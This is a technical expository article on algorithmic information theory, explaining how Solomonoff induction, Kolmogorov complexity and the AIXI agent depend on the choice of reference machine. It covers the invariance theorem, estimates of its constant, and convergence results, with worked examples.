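# How universal priors and AIXI depend on the choice of reference machine

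## What is a reference machine, and what depends on it?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It starts with every hypothesis that a computer program can express, gives simpler hypotheses higher initial probabilities, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action with AIXI, an agent that starts with the same kind of beliefs about its surroundings and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under those beliefs. Neither scheme can run on a real computer, because the sums involve infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. Researchers treat them as ideals that real learning systems might approximate.

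Both schemes measure simplicity by program length in bits. But a program has a length only relative to a language or, in the theory's terms, a machine. The *reference machine* is the machine chosen to define program length. Infinitely many machines could fill this role, and the choice can change what counts as simple.

### Machines that run other machines

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an imaginary computer reduced to its essentials: a tape that never runs out, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each such machine does one job. A *universal machine* does every job, because its input begins with a code for the machine it is to imitate. If $\langle T\rangle$ is the code for machine $T$, then a universal machine $U$ satisfies

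$$U(\langle T\rangle p) = T(p)$$

for every machine $T$ and every input $p$. A laptop is the familiar case. Its hardware stays the same, and the program in its memory turns it into one special-purpose machine or another.

There are infinitely many universal machines because there are infinitely many ways to code the machines they imitate. Suppose someone numbers all the Turing machines in a list and lets the code for machine $i$ be $i-1$ zeros followed by a one, so machine 10 has a 10-bit code and machine 1,000 has a 1,000-bit code. Swapping these two entries gives a second universal machine that meets the definition just as well, but the machine that had the 10-bit code now has the 1,000-bit code, and vice versa. As Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, a universal machine's output depends only on which machine it imitates and on what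 input, so choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a code.

Two refinements matter because the theory feeds machines random bits. First, it has to be clear where a program ends. On a *prefix-free* machine, no valid program is the beginning of another. The codes in the toy list have this property because each ends at its first 1. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the numbers $2^{-\ell(p)}$, where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, add up to at most one over all valid programs, so they can serve as probabilities.

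Prefix-free machines suit finite outputs because they print a string and halt. For sequences that may go on forever, the theory uses *monotone* machines, which read their input and write their output from left to right. They never erase output, so more input can extend what they have printed but cannot change it. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) describes a monotone machine that runs out of input as waiting for more.

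### From program length to probability

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it on the reference machine:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate the idea with two numbers of a thousand digits each. One is a thousand 9s in a row, which takes about twenty-five characters to describe in English. The other is random, and the only way to specify it is to write it out. Complexity also depends on the machine $U$. For any string, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is a single bit, because a designer can assign the string a one-bit code. Rathmanner and Hutter regard such machines as pathological, since their designer would need to know the string in advance. For two universal machines fixed beforehand, the invariance theorem limits the difference in a string's complexity to a constant that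 is the same for all strings.

Complexity picks out one program, the shortest. The *Solomonoff prior* counts all of them. Feed a universal monotone machine with the results of fair coin flips and ask how likely it is that the output begins with $x$. Coin flips produce any particular program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so the answer is a sum:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

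The sum includes only minimal programs, those that stop yielding $x$ if their last bit is cut off, because otherwise it would count the same coin flips twice. A ten-bit program contributes about a thousandth and a twenty-bit program about a millionth, so strings with short programs get most of the probability. However, Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that $M$ and the length of the shortest program do not agree even up to an additive constant.

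Nor is $M$ quite a probability distribution. Some programs print $x$ and then fall silent. They count towards $M(x)$ but not towards $M(x0)$ or $M(x1)$, so the chances of the two possible next bits can add up to less than the whole. The name for a function with this kind of leak is *semimeasure*. It satisfies

$$\nu(\epsilon)\le 1,\qquad \nu(x)\ge \nu(x0)+\nu(x1),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the empty string. An ordinary probability measure has equality in both places.

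We can't filter out all the leaky programs because, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, no algorithm can determine which programs define proper probabilities. They discuss two interpretations of the lost probability. It may be the chance that the sequence ends, which for an agent would mean death, or it may be ignorance about what comes next. They know of no strong argument that it tends to coincide with a chance of death.

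Sterkenburg sees the leak mainly as a formal necessity, for a reason that goes back to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence by choosing, at every step, a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor never learns this sequence. So no computable predictor learns every computable pattern, and no program can list all computable probability measures. The obstacle disappears if semimeasures are allowed and computability is relaxed to *lower semicomputability*. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below. For $M$, the program runs all possible inputs in parallel and adds each contribution as it appears, though nobody can tell at any stage how much is still missing. A program can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and $M$ is itself one of them.

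### Mixtures, dominance and prediction

The mathematician Leonid Levin found a second route to the same kind of prior around 1970. Every monotone machine $T$, fed with coin flips, yields a lower semicomputable semimeasure, and apart from a technicality about the empty string every such semimeasure comes from some machine. A list of machines is therefore a list of hypotheses. A *universal mixture* is a weighted average of them all:

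$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x),\qquad w_i>0,\qquad \sum_i w_i\le 1.$$

The weights themselves have to be lower semicomputable. Because no weight is zero, the mixture never falls below a fixed fraction of any of its components:

$$\xi(x)\ge w_i\,\nu_i(x)\quad\text{for every string }x.$$

This property is called *dominance*. It holds because every term in the sum is non-negative, so the sum is at least as large as its $i$-th term. The constant $w_i$ depends on the hypothesis but not on the string. Dominance is a strong requirement, and Young gives the example of a machine that copies its input. When its input is coin flips, this machine assigns every string a positive probability, but a string of $n$ zeros gets only $2^{-n}$, while a machine that always prints zeros gives that string probability one. The copying machine therefore fails dominance, because $2^{-n}$ falls below any fixed positive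 constant as $n$ grows.

To predict, one conditions on the data so far. The probability that the next bit is 1 after the string $x$ is

$$\xi(1\mid x)=\frac{\xi(x1)}{\xi(x)}.$$

This ratio follows from Bayesian updating. After data $x$, hypothesis $i$ has weight $w_i\nu_i(x)/\xi(x)$, so hypotheses that gave the data a high probability gain weight relative to those that gave it a low one.

The toy list shows how the machine enters. Let entry 3 be the copying machine, which amounts to the hypothesis of a fair coin, and let entry 10 be a machine that prints ones for ever. Their weights are $2^{-3}$ and $2^{-10}$. After $n$ ones in a row the coin hypothesis has assigned the data probability $2^{-n}$ and the other hypothesis has assigned it 1. The two draw level after seven ones, at which point the mixture of the pair gives a further one probability 3/4. After seventeen ones, the odds in favour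 of "ones for ever" are 1,024 to 1. On the second machine, with entries 10 and 1,000 swapped, the same hypothesis starts with a weight of $2^{-1000}$, and it draws level with the coin only after 997 ones. After seventeen, a predictor that uses this machine still puts the chance of another one at practically one half. (The example leaves out the infinitely many other entries, some of which also print ones. With those in the sum, the second predictor could catch on sooner.)

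### Choosing a machine is choosing weights

In the toy case, a hypothesis had weight $2^{-i}$ because its code was $i$ bits long. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that this connection holds in general by showing that the Solomonoff priors and the universal mixtures are exactly the same set of priors. Earlier work had shown only that any Solomonoff prior and any universal mixture stay within constant factors of each other.

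One direction is a matter of sorting programs. Every program that makes $U$ print anything consists of a code for some machine $T_i$ followed by an input for that machine. Grouping the terms of the Solomonoff sum by machine gives

$$M(x)=\sum_i 2^{-\ell(\langle T_i\rangle)}\,\lambda_{T_i}(x),$$

where $\lambda_{T_i}$ is the semimeasure that machine $T_i$ yields on coin flips. This is a universal mixture, and the weight of each machine is two to the minus the length of its code. For the other direction, start with any admissible weights. Write each weight as a sum of powers of one half, and use a standard coding theorem to find prefix-free code words of matching lengths. Then build a machine that reads a code word and runs the corresponding $T_i$. Its Solomonoff prior is the mixture one started from.

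That second step had a small gap. Several machines can yield the same semimeasure, so a list that covers all the semimeasures may leave out some machines, and a machine built on such a list may not be universal. Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, noticed this and fixed it by showing that the list only needs to include one universal machine, which the new machine can use to imitate all the others.

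He also extended the result in two ways that bear on the choice of machine. First, the bits need not come from a fair coin. Any computable source leads to the same class of priors, as long as it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability and gives every machine's code a positive chance of coming up. This weakens the usual link between the Solomonoff prior and Occam's razor. The second extension concerns the weights $2^{-K(i)}$, where $K(i)$ is the complexity of the hypothesis's number on the list. Hutter had argued that these weights are optimal, essentially because they dominate all other lower semicomputable weights. Sterkenburg proved that every universal mixture can be rewritten with weights that have this property, and he concludes that the optimality is meaningless because it cannot favour one mixture over another.

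Sterkenburg's 2026 chapter presents these results together as a representation theorem. Choosing a reference machine sets the initial weights of all the hypotheses, and any assignment of positive weights that is lower semicomputable and sums to at most one corresponds to some reference machine.

The set of priors that dominate all others is larger still. Wood and colleagues take a dominant semimeasure and alter it so that the first bit is 0 or 1 with probability one half each, without losing any probability. They halve the values on longer strings, which keeps the result dominant. But the result is not a universal mixture, because a universal mixture must lose some probability at every step, as some of its programs stop at every length. In Young's terms, the machine behind the altered prior is *optimal*, meaning that its prior dominates all others, but not *universal*, because it always prints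 something and so cannot imitate a machine that prints nothing. Since the proofs that Solomonoff's method converges rely only on dominance, Wood and colleagues ask whether the extra structure of true Solomonoff priors improves prediction.

### From predicting to acting

The definitions we need for AIXI follow Leike and Hutter (2015), *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. At each step $t$, an agent chooses an action $a_t$ and then receives a *percept* $e_t$ from its surroundings, made up of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. Actions and percepts come from finite sets. The *history* is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action for every history.

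An *environment* $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability of each percept after any history and action. More exactly, it is a semimeasure over percepts, since the interaction may end. It must be *chronological*, meaning that a percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. The expression $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ stands for the probability of the first $t$ percepts given the first $t$ actions.

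Rewards at different times need not count equally. A *discount function* gives step $t$ the weight $\gamma_t\ge 0$, and the weights have a finite sum. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the sum of the weights from step $t$ onwards. If $\Gamma_{m+1}=0$ for some $m$, so that nothing after step $m$ counts, the agent has a *finite lifetime*, and the smallest such $m$ is its length. The *value* of a policy in an environment is its expected discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

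$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}=\frac{1}{\Gamma_1}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma_t\,\mathbb{E}[r_t].$$

The value $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$ after a history $h$ is the same quantity computed over the remaining steps, with the probabilities conditioned on $h$ and the sum divided by the remaining weight.

Lost probability counts as zero reward from then on. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, which allows rewards outside the 0-to-1 range, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 half the time and otherwise ends the interaction. With discount weights $1/2, 1/4, 1/8$ and so on, always taking action 1 has value 1, and always taking action 2 has value only 2/3.

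The universal mixture carries over with environments in place of sequences:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}).$$

AIXI is a policy that has the highest possible value in $\xi$ after every history. Under the assumptions above, such a policy always exists. There may be several, because two actions can tie for the highest value, and the definition then allows either.

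The reference machine enters AIXI only through the weights $w_\nu$. The usual formula sets $w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the complexity of the environment's number in a list of all environments. These weights depend on the reference machine because $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs this number on that machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls a prior of this kind the natural choice, but warns that the choice of universal prior can affect whether AIXI ends up acting optimally.

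In practice, authors pick a machine without further discussion. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) defines universal machines, notes that they exist and fixes one as "the reference machine". Leike and Hutter call the choice a big open question of the field. The theory measures the simplicity of a hypothesis with a single number, but that number is undefined until someone chooses a machine. Sterkenburg observes that all of Solomonoff's predictors share the property that recommends them, eventual success on every computable sequence, so this property can't help us choose. "Ones for ever" takes ten bits to describe on the first toy machine and a thousand on the second, although both machines meet every condition in the definitions.

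## What does the invariance theorem guarantee, and how large can the constant be?

The code lists of the two toy machines differ in only two entries, so converting a program for one machine into a program for the other means, at worst, replacing a 10-bit code with a 1,000-bit one. No string's complexity can therefore differ by more than 990 bits between the machines, which is the difference between their codes for "ones for ever". The *invariance theorem* gives a limit of this kind for any two universal machines.

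Without such a limit, an object's complexity would depend as much on the language as on the object. Li and Vitányi point out in *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2008) that some programming languages have short programs for symbolic computations and others for arithmetic, although all of them are universal. They add that it is far from obvious in advance that a language-independent measure is possible.

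### The theorem and its proof

Let $U$ be a universal machine and $T$ any machine at all. Then there is a number $b$ such that

$$K_U(x)\le K_T(x)+b\quad\text{for every string }x.$$

For the proof, let $q$ be the shortest program that makes $T$ print $x$. (If there is none, $K_T(x)$ is infinite and there is nothing to prove.) Because $U$ is universal, $U(\langle T\rangle q)=T(q)=x$. So $\langle T\rangle q$ is a program for $x$ on $U$, and the shortest one cannot be longer:

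$$K_U(x)\le \ell(\langle T\rangle)+\ell(q)=\ell(\langle T\rangle)+K_T(x).$$

Hence we can take $b=\ell(\langle T\rangle)$, which does not depend on $x$ and need not be large. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, codes a machine by writing its number on the list in binary, with a marker for where the digits end. Machine 1,000 then takes 19 bits, rather than the thousand it takes in the toy list.

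Now let $T$ be a second universal machine $V$. The number $b$ becomes a *compiler length*, the extra bits that $U$ needs to run $V$'s programs. Write $b_{UV}$ for it, and $b_{VU}$ for the extra bits that $V$ needs to run $U$'s programs. Applying the theorem in both directions gives

$$-b_{UV}\;\le\; K_V(x)-K_U(x)\;\le\; b_{VU}\quad\text{for every string }x.$$

The *additive constant* of the pair, the largest difference between the two complexities, is therefore at most the length of the longer compiler. In Bédard's example, placing a LISP interpreter written in Python in front of any LISP program gives a Python program, so the shortest Python program for a string is longer than the shortest LISP program by at most the length of the interpreter.

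Solomonoff published essentially this result in 1964 and described the prefix as "translation instructions" from one machine to the other. Kolmogorov proved it independently in 1965, in a paper that appeared in English as *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968).

The proof requires that a universal machine can simulate any other machine by reading a fixed prefix followed by that machine's program, unaltered. Bédard describes a machine that can simulate every other but expects the program as a row of ones, so a ten-bit program becomes more than a thousand symbols long. No constant bounds this increase in length for all programs, so the theorem fails for such a machine.

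### One constant for every string, any complexity for one string

The invariance theorem guarantees that, for any two universal machines, a string's complexity on one differs from its complexity on the other by at most a constant, which is the same for every string. The constant depends on the two machines, and no single constant works for all pairs of machines, even for one fixed string. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a string has roughly the same complexity on every universal machine.

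A designer who knows the string can give it a one-bit code. Putting $k-1$ zeros in front of every program then raises the string's complexity to any chosen number $k$. The padding comes from *Exposition of the Muchnik-Positselsky Construction of a Prefix Free Entropy Function* (Allender, Friedman and Gasarch, 2010).

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, works out an extreme case. He measures a string by the probability $P_U(s)$ that a universal prefix-free machine $U$, fed with coin flips, prints exactly $s$ and halts. Start with an ordinary machine, $U_{\text{nice}}$, and toss a coin a million times to get a string $s$. Almost certainly $U_{\text{nice}}$ has no short program for $s$, so

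$$P_{U_{\text{nice}}}(s)\approx 2^{-1{,}000{,}000}.$$

Now define a second machine by

$$U_{\text{bad}}(0)=s,\qquad U_{\text{bad}}(1y)=U_{\text{nice}}(y).$$

This machine is universal, because putting a 1 in front of any program for $U_{\text{nice}}$ gives a program for $U_{\text{bad}}$ with the same output. But the first coin flip alone produces $s$ half the time, and some longer programs produce it too, so $P_{U_{\text{bad}}}(s)>\tfrac12$. Müller observes that $U_{\text{bad}}$ seems quite unnatural, but the theory gives no reason to consider it the worse choice.

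The invariance theorem holds for this pair. $U_{\text{bad}}$ needs one extra bit to run programs written for $U_{\text{nice}}$. In the other direction, $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs a copy of $s$, so the additive constant is about a million bits. This constant is a worst case, and only $s$, the string around which Müller built $U_{\text{bad}}$, comes near it. Every other string has a complexity exactly one bit higher on $U_{\text{bad}}$ than on $U_{\text{nice}}$, since the only new program prints $s$.

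He also built $U_{\text{bad}}$ after he had the string. If he had fixed the machine before tossing the coin, the chance of getting the string with the one-bit program would have been $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Machines can differ over which strings are simple, but none can compress most strings of length $n$ by more than two bits. Only $2^{n-2}-1$ programs are shorter than $n-2$ bits, so on any machine more than three quarters of these strings have complexity $n-2$ or more.

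If the string $x$ is simpler than $y$ on $U$ by more than $b_{UV}+b_{VU}$ bits, it is also simpler on $V$, because moving to $V$ raises the complexity of $x$ by at most $b_{VU}$ and lowers that of $y$ by at most $b_{UV}$. For smaller gaps, the order can reverse. A change that shifts every complexity equally, like the extra zeros of Allender and colleagues, preserves both the order and the ratio between any two prior weights $2^{-K}$, so only uneven changes can alter them.

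### Results that hold on every machine, and some that do not

Many theorems about complexity remain true if every value changes by a bounded amount. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, describe these as $O(1)$-robust. Write $C$ for *plain* complexity, which does without the condition that programs be prefix-free. One robust theorem is the inequality

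$$C(x,y)\le C(x)+C(y)+O(\log n)$$

for the complexity of a pair of strings of length at most $n$. The last term grows without limit, so it absorbs whatever constant separates two machines.

Other theorems must be restated slightly to hold after a bounded change to complexity. No program can compute the complexity of every string, but a bounded change can make an uncomputable function computable. The usual proof also shows that every function within a bounded distance of complexity is uncomputable. On every machine and for every $n$, some $n$-bit string has complexity at least $n$. Subtracting a large enough constant from all the values makes this false, but there is still a constant $c$ such that, for every $n$, some $n$-bit string has a value of at least $n-c$.

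A few results do depend on the machine, and the simplest concerns parity. If we put 1 or 01 in front of each program for a universal machine, whichever makes the total length even, every complexity on the new machine is even. If we then add one more bit in front of each program, every complexity is odd.

The padded machine is no longer universal. To imitate a machine that accepts every input, it would have to accept a fixed prefix followed by any string, but half of those combinations have odd length. It is still *optimal* in Kolmogorov's sense: for every machine $T$ there is a constant $c$ such that its complexities exceed those of $T$ by at most $c$. The proof of the invariance theorem shows that every universal machine is optimal, but the converse fails, as the padded machine shows.

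Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every optimal machine, some universal machine gives exactly the same plain complexities. A program that begins with a long enough run of zeros is never the shortest program for anything, because stating the length of the run takes fewer bits than writing it out. A designer can therefore assign all the programs that begin this way to a universal machine without changing any complexity. So some universal machines give only even complexities and others only odd ones.

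The distinction does matter for probabilities. One example is the altered prior of Wood and colleagues, which dominates all others without being a universal mixture. Bauwens and colleagues credit another to J. Miller, who found an optimal prefix-free machine on which the probability of printing any given string is an exact power of two. On a universal prefix-free machine, this probability always has algorithmically random binary digits, so it can never be a power of two.

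Muchnik and Positselsky's *Kolmogorov entropy in the context of computability theory* (2002) gives a less trivial case of dependence on the machine. It studies the set of all pairs $(x,n)$ for which the complexity of $x$ is below $n$. A program can list this set, but no program can decide membership in it. On every machine, a method that can look up membership in the set can determine whether an arbitrary program halts, provided the method may run forever when a looked-up answer is false. A *truth-table* method must also fix its questions in advance and reach a verdict for every possible combination of answers, including false ones. Martin Kummer proved that such a method exists on every machine for plain complexity. For prefix complexity, it exists on some machines but not on others.

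The positive half has a short proof. Take any prefix complexity function and raise each value by one, two or three bits, so that the value for the string of $x$ zeros followed by a one is odd if program number $x$ halts and even if it does not. The result is also a prefix complexity function, and the parity of one of its values settles whether program $x$ halts. The negative half is harder to prove. In the version by Allender and colleagues, the builder of the machine plays a finite game against each candidate method, lowering a few complexities at a time until the method gives a wrong answer on some input. Applying the parity construction to a machine on which no truth-table method works gives another machine on which one does, and the two machines' complexities never differ by more than three bits.

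### Estimates of the constant

A designer can make the additive constant arbitrarily large, so estimates of it concern machines that people would regard as reasonable. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could remove the constant without an arbitrary choice, but he supposed that reasonable choices would give complexity estimates that differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. The complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would then be, for practical purposes, a definite number.

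He did not explain how to choose such a machine, as Levin complained in a 1977 paper that Bauwens and colleagues quote at length. Levin also thought that hundreds of bits could be too many. Complexity often appears in an exponent, as in the weight $2^{-K}$, and there, he wrote, only a constant of tens of bits is acceptable in practice. He proposed a concrete machine and thought that one version of it would meet this standard. Ideally he wanted to reduce the arbitrariness to a few bits, but that would require a very explicit idea of what makes a measure natural. According to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody seems to have used Levin's machine since.

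They base their own estimate on programming practice, where a compiler length is the size of the smallest interpreter for one language written in another. On 8-bit computers with 32 kilobytes of memory, an interpreter for a language such as Pascal could sometimes fit into several kilobytes, or tens of thousands of bits. From this they suggest constants between $10^4$ and $10^5$ bits, the range Kolmogorov had hoped to avoid. They call the analogy rough, and it probably overestimates the constants, since nobody wrote those interpreters to be as short as possible and languages designed for brevity give much smaller ones. Neither Kolmogorov nor Levin supported the lower figures with a calculation.

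The freedom to choose the reference machine makes the constant unbounded, but it also helps mathematicians who want explicit numbers in their theorems. If a proof needs the complexity of $A(x)$ to exceed that of $x$ by very little, for some computable function $A$, they can choose a machine that makes this true. Bauwens and colleagues define a new machine $U'$ by $U'(1p)=U(p)$ and $U'(0p)=A(U'(p))$. No complexity rises by more than one bit, and applying $A$ now adds at most one bit. They use the same method with ten-bit codes to build in about a hundred chosen functions at once. Müller's construction has the same structure, but it builds in a random string instead of useful functions.

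### What the constant amounts to

For long strings a fixed constant soon becomes small in relative terms. If two machines have an additive constant $c$, then for a string of $n$ symbols

$$\frac{|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|}{n}\le\frac{c}{n},$$

which tends to zero as $n$ grows. A constant of 300 bits allows a difference of 0.3 bits per symbol in a string of a thousand symbols and 0.0003 in a string of a million. In Kolmogorov's department at Moscow State University, experiments in which people guessed how literary texts continue gave upper estimates of roughly one bit per letter for a reader who knows the language. At that rate a novel of three million letters has a complexity of about three million bits, so a few hundred bits would be about one part in ten thousand, and even $10^5$ bits would be about three per cent.

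The constant is usually set aside because it is irrelevant for long enough strings. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* gives this reason, and *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach* (2010) describes complexity as invariant enough to be a fundamental characteristic of an object. But Kolmogorov explicitly intended the theorem for quantities so large that the constant is negligible beside them. He wrote that it is meaningless to ask how much information the sequence 0110 conveys about the sequence 1100. Müller adds that artificial intelligence and physics often deal with short strings.

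In prediction, a prior weight depends on the complexity of the hypothesis, not of the data. Suppose that two hypotheses have codes of equal length on one machine, but on another machine the first hypothesis's code is 300 bits longer than the second's. On the second machine, the prior odds are then $2^{300}$ (about $2\times10^{90}$) to one against the first hypothesis. Each observation that is twice as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second halves these odds, so it takes 300 such observations to make them even.

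Observations are often less informative than that. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, each toss gives on average only about 0.029 bits of evidence for that hypothesis over the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The table applies this arithmetic to constants of the sizes that Levin, Kolmogorov, and Bauwens and colleagues had in mind, assuming that the whole constant counts against the true hypothesis.

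| Extra code length | Odds against the hypothesis | Observations at two to one | Tosses of the 60% coin | Bits per symbol, million-symbol string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | about $10^9$ to 1 | 30 | about 1,000 | 0.00003 |
| 300 bits | about $2\times10^{90}$ to 1 | 300 | about 10,300 | 0.0003 |
| 100,000 bits | about $10^{30{,}103}$ to 1 | 100,000 | about 3.4 million | 0.1 |

Complexity also appears in an exponent in statistical tests. Anyone who saw a coin land tails a thousand times in a row would conclude that it is unfair, although a fair coin is just as likely to produce any other particular sequence of that length. The algorithmic explanation is that this sequence is simple. Bauwens and colleagues multiply the probability of an event $A$ by $2^{C(A)}$, roughly the number of events that are at least as simple, and treat the product as an effective p-value. An event of complexity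 100 and probability $2^{-1000}$ has an effective p-value of $2^{-900}$. An event of complexity 1,000 and probability $2^{-2000}$ has one of $2^{-1000}$, so it is stronger evidence. But if another machine adds 150 bits to the second complexity and none to the first, the order reverses, and a constant of a few hundred bits allows that. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of using any particular complexity function as a formal standard of statistical proof in court.

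For a predictor, though, the penalty applies only once. Sterkenburg's chapter gives a bound on *log loss*, which is $-\log_2 p$ bits whenever something happens to which the predictor gave probability $p$. On any sequence, the total loss of a mixture exceeds that of its $i$-th component by at most $-\log_2 w_i$, where $w_i$ is the component's weight. Making a hypothesis's code 300 bits longer raises this bound by 300 bits in total, over all the predictions the mixture will ever make. If the hypothesis takes 50 bits on one machine and 350 on the other, the second code is always seven times as long, but the evidence needed to make up the difference does not grow as more data arrives.

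## Does the choice of machine stop mattering as a predictor sees more data?

The bound on a mixture's total log loss follows from dominance in a few lines. Write $x_{<t}$ for the symbols before step $t$. At that step the mixture gives the symbol that actually comes the probability $\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})$, which is the ratio $\xi(x_{1:t})/\xi(x_{<t})$. When we multiply these ratios together, everything cancels except the last numerator (taking $\xi(\epsilon)=1$). The total loss is therefore

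$$L_\xi(x_{1:n})=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})=-\log_2\xi(x_{1:n}).$$

The same formula holds for any component $\nu_i$ that is an ordinary probability measure. Subtracting one loss from the other and using $\xi\ge w_i\nu_i$ gives

$$L_\xi(x)-L_{\nu_i}(x)=\log_2\frac{\nu_i(x)}{\xi(x)}\le-\log_2 w_i .$$

The bound doesn't depend on where the data come from, so it holds even for a sequence that an opponent has picked to cause as much loss as possible. Sterkenburg turns to losses because a more direct guarantee fails. The mixture can fail to converge to the right predictions on a sequence even when one of its components does.

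The same argument compares two reference machines. Let $M_U$ and $M_V$ be the Solomonoff priors of universal machines $U$ and $V$. A prefix of $b_{UV}$ bits lets $U$ run any program for $V$, so $M_U(x)\ge 2^{-b_{UV}}M_V(x)$ for every string, and the reverse inequality holds with $b_{VU}$. In terms of losses,

$$-b_{VU}\le L_{M_U}(x)-L_{M_V}(x)\le b_{UV}\quad\text{for every string }x.$$

This is the invariance theorem again, with losses in place of complexities.

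### From bounded loss to agreement

A bounded total loss forces the predictions themselves to improve. Suppose first that the data follow a fixed computable sequence with no randomness. For any probability $p$, the gap $1-p$ is at most $-\ln p$, so the loss bound gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-M(x_t\mid x_{<t})\bigr)\le K\ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the complexity of the sequence on the reference machine. An infinite sum of positive terms can be finite only if the terms tend to zero, so the probability that $M$ gives to the correct next symbol tends to one. Rathmanner and Hutter add that the shortfall at step $t$ is below $1/t$ for all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

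Solomonoff proved the corresponding result for random data in 1978. Let $\mu$ be any computable probability measure and let the data come from it. Then the expected total of the squared differences between the predictions of $M$ and the true probabilities satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\sum_{a}\bigl(M(a\mid x_{<t})-\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2\le K(\mu)\ln 2+O(1),$$

where $a$ runs over the possible next symbols. By the loss bound, the expected excess loss of $M$ over $\mu$ is at most about $K(\mu)$ bits, and the squared differences add up to at most $\ln 2$ times that excess.

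Changing the machine alters $K(\mu)$ by at most the additive constant $c$, so it raises the leading term by at most $c\ln 2$, or about 208 when $c$ is 300 bits. Rathmanner and Hutter show that when the source is not computable, for example when a coin's bias is an incomputable number, $M$ still does nearly as well as any computable mixture $\xi$, with an extra expected loss of about $K(\xi)$ bits. Changing the machine again affects only this constant.

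A quantity with a finite expected value is finite with probability one. So, for almost every sequence that $\mu$ can generate, the squared differences have a finite sum and shrink to zero. This is true of both $M_U$ and $M_V$, so their predictions approach the true probabilities and hence each other.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger kind of agreement in 1962. Suppose that a probability measure $p$ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to another measure $p'$, meaning that $p'$ gives positive probability to every event to which $p$ does. If we update both on the same growing data, the *total variation distance* between them tends to zero *$p$-almost surely*, which means on all sequences except a set to which $p$ gives probability zero. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two measures give to any one event, including events that involve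 the whole infinite future.

This theorem is the standard reply to the charge that the choice of reference machine is arbitrary. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls it the convergence reply: different machines give different priors, but the differences disappear as data accumulates. He derives it from the fact that any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, assuming that both have first been rescaled into ordinary probability measures. But dominance holds between the original priors, and Neth does not show that it survives the rescaling. The argument through a computable source $\mu$ avoids this problem but has to assume that such a source exists.

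### Ones for a thousand places

An example shows how a machine's bias disappears and how long that can take. Suppose a reference machine gives weight $1/2$ to the hypothesis "ones for 1,000 places, then zeros", weight $2^{-20}$ to "ones forever", and the remaining weight to "zeros forever". Suppose also that the data are all ones.

The first 1 rules out "zeros for ever", and the predictor loses almost exactly one bit. Both remaining hypotheses give each of the next 999 ones probability one, so the predictor loses nothing on them and the odds between the two hypotheses stay at $2^{19}$, or 524,288, to one in favour of a switch to zeros. At place 1,001 the predictor therefore gives another one a probability of 1 in 524,289. When the one comes, the predictor loses just over 19 bits, and "ones for ever" is the only hypothesis left, so every later prediction is correct. The total loss is 20 bits,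 exactly the ceiling $-\log_2 2^{-20}$. A real universal mixture would contain infinitely many other hypotheses, which would change the individual losses, but the ceiling of 20 bits would still hold.

Exchanging the weights of the first two hypotheses gives a second machine. The two predictors give identical probabilities over the first 1,000 places, so nobody could tell them apart by their past performance. At place 1,001 their forecasts are nearly opposite. The first predictor incurs the 19-bit loss if a one comes, and the second incurs it if a zero comes.

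The table in the previous section assumed that every observation bears on the two hypotheses. In this example, the first 1,000 observations give no evidence about which hypothesis is true, and observation 1,001 shows which one is. A designer could put the switch at the trillionth observation instead and still give the hypothesis weight $1/2$. The loss bound limits how large the surprise can be, but not when it happens.

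At any time, we can bound the remaining loss by using a hypothesis's updated weight in place of its original one. After 1,000 ones, the updated weight of "ones for ever" is still only $1/524{,}289$, so a loss of just over 19 bits remains possible. After 1,001 ones, the weight is 1 and no further loss is possible. In practice, we can't tell how much loss remains possible for a predictor, because we would need to know which hypothesis is true.

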